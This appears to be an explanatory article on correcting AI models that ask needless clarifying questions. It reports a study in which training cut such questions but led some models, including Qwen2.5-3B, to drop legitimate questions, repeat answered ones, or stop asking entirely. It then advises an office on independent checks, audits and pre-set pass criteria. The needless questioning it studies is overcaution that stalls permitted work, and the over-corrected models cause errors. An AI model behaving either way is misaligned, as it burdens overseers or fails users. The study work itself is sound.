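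The researchers set four conditions before each run. The overseer's rate of intervention and the total burden of watching and correcting each had to fall by at least half. The model could lose no more than 10 of about 100 legitimate questions, and no more than 5 points on a test of general ability.

They trained five models, four of them three times, on the corrections and examples of the model's own good replies. Ordinary training met all four conditions in 9 of 13 runs. In all three runs with Qwen2.5-3B, the burden fell by more than three quarters, but the model stopped asking 11 to 14 legitimate questions. It also began to repeat questions the user had already answered. Someone who checked only whether the needless questions had stopped would have approved all three runs.

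Zavattari and colleagues then tried to make the correction more precise by training only the layers that affected the decision to ask. This worked in all three runs with Qwen2.5-3B but in only 4 of 13 runs overall. One model stopped asking questions altogether, even when the request was ambiguous. The researchers had written down two rules for predicting when the narrower method would work, and both failed on new models. For now, a developer has to try a correction on each model to find out what else it changes.

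### When a loop corrects errors

Corrections reduce errors only if they are based on a source independent of the AI's drafts and earlier corrections. For the brief, that source is the filing. Comparing a figure with last quarter's brief can show that it looks odd, but not which number is correct, because the AI may have written last quarter's brief too. For a memo that calls for judgement, the nearest equivalent is an expert who answers the question before seeing the draft, or the eventual outcome if the office can wait for it.

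The office also needs to randomly audit unchecked outputs and outputs that reviewers approved. It should keep some of the audited cases out of its instructions and training data so that it can test changes on fresh cases.

Every correction needs to include the cause of the error, because the same mistake can need different fixes. In four of the five models that Zavattari and colleagues studied, internal signals correctly marked the request as clear, but the model still asked for clarification. In the fifth, needless questions accompanied real uncertainty. Training a model to recognise clear requests might help the fifth but would not address the problem in the other four. An analyst can't see these signals, but can record whether a wrong figure came from an ambiguous request, a damaged file or a misread column.

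Finally, the office should test each change before using it and decide beforehand what counts as a pass. For the new revenue instruction, the analyst could require correct figures on 20 filings that used to cause errors and no errors on 60 requests that the AI used to handle correctly. Even if all 60 are correct, the change could plausibly spoil up to 5% of such requests, so the audits have to continue. If the new wording fails, the analyst can go back to the old wording and keep looking up every second-quarter figure.
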